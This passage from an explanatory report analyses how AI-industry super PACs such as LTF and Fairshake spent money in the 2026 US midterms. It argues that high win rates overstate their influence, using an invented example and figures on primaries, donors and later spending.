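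Stan also cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but the Republicans it backed had lost too. If voters had been punishing LTF for opposing strict rules, Republicans whose backers wanted strict rules should have done better than LTF's. The simplest explanation is that 2026 was a bad year for Republicans, who won only 175 House seats.

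### Why a high win rate proves little

Nearly all the candidates a super PAC supports can win even if its spending has no effect. In this invented example, Group A mostly supports candidates who have a 95 per cent chance of winning without its help, and its ads have no effect. Group B supports only candidates in even races and raises their chances from 50 to 60 per cent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
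| Races | 18 safe, 2 even | 20 even |
| Expected wins without its money | 18.1 | 10 |
| Expected wins with its money | 18.1 | 12 |
| Win rate | 91 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Extra wins it caused | 0 | 2 |

Group A can advertise a higher win rate even though it wasted its money, so a lawmaker who knows only the win rates will fear the wrong group.

Fairshake's record resembles Group A's. White reports that its spokesman said in November that the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, about 92 per cent. But in competitive races, it backed the winner only about half the time.

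In the primaries for 88 House and Senate seats, AI and crypto super PACs together achieved their goal in 80 (91 per cent), missed it in four and had mixed results in four, according to White. Counting dollars gives a better picture of what donors got for their money, and 28 per cent of the groups' $133.8 million went to the losing side because the defeats were unusually expensive.

LTF alone spent about $13 million, a third of its independent expenditures, on the Bores and Graham races. By its own standard, it won the Bores race and lost the Graham race. But the congressman who won the Bores race had co-sponsored the same AI law as Bores, so counting that race as a victory exaggerates what LTF achieved.

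An expensive defeat does not prove that the money backfired. A super PAC often spends most when its candidate is in trouble, so large sums and defeats can go together even if the ads help. Fairshake spent $58.6 million on the four competitive general election races it entered, and its candidates lost three of them. They might have lost by more without the money. To show that the support hurt, critics would need evidence that the candidates did worse than similar ones without it, or that voters abandoned them after learning about the donors.

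White argues that most of the industries' money in competitive races went to losing candidates, and that lawmakers therefore have less reason to fear the industries. *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an In These Times opinion piece by Maegan Llerena and Theo Oshiro, makes a stronger claim in its headline. The results better support White's more careful criticism.

LTF has a reasonable defence of its spending on safe seats. Members from those districts can stay in Congress for decades, and a group that wants a national AI law needs allies in both parties, whichever is in power. If a sure winner remembers LTF's help, the group may get more for its money than it would in a close race. But this defence is about influence over members of Congress and doesn't support the idea that LTF can decide elections, which is what would make its opponents afraid.

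### Fewer ads after the New York primary

Sledge found that the AI networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and then sharply cut their spending on congressional races. Campaign finance and industry observers told him that the super PACs had realised how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group critical of corporate money, said the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

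If he is right, progressives had partly succeeded without persuading any candidate to refuse the money, because a donor will stop running ads that it expects to hurt a candidate it supports. This would also be the closest parallel to AIPAC, which began to hide its spending when its name became a problem.

But LTF had other reasons to hold back. Ads usually matter more in primaries, where voters cannot rely on party labels and fewer people take part. A group that supports both parties also has reason to avoid races that might decide which party controls Congress, because helping one side angers the other. LTF spent $4.8 million for Graham even though her opponent was already attacking her over data centres, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that it feared hurting its candidates. Public First, which wants stricter rules, also avoided most close races.

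### LTF's money and plans after the midterms

LTF's main committee seems to have raised almost nothing from donors after February 2026, when a gift from Andreessen and Horowitz brought its total to $75.1 million. White's December tally and an earlier count by Duong both give that total.

Its affiliate Think Big did better, with donations rising from $500,000 in Duong's count to $5.5 million by December. The extra $5 million must have come from someone other than Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans, because their $75 million all went to the main committee. The totals do not show whether it arrived before or after Casar said on 30 September that the pressure was working. Even if all of it came later, the network raised far less in the last nine months of the campaign than in February alone.

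This is consistent with donors losing enthusiasm, as Greg Brockman certainly did. But LTF still had money left at the end of the campaign, so its remaining donors had little reason to give more. Its nonprofit may also have raised money out of public view.

AI donors in general kept giving. By late September, AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to the industry's super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center. LTF's super PACs received less than half of that. Some of the rest went to groups that want stricter regulation, so the total reflects the industry's interest in politics more than its support for LTF.

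Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. He was not a donor to LTF, and OpenAI had already distanced itself from the group. But a technology executive who thinks the spending is ineffective has a reason to stop giving, even without sharing Casar's objections to it.

Candidates changed their behaviour less than donors did. None of the Democrats LTF endorsed appears to have refused its support after Casar's September appeal. They had even less reason to refuse it after the election, when no ads were running and a refusal would have drawn attention to help they had already received.

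LTF does not appear to have announced a budget or a list of targets for 2028. Stan reports that LTF had roughly $20 million left. Andreessen and Horowitz could more than double that by repeating their February gift, and they have shown no sign of sharing Brockman's doubts.
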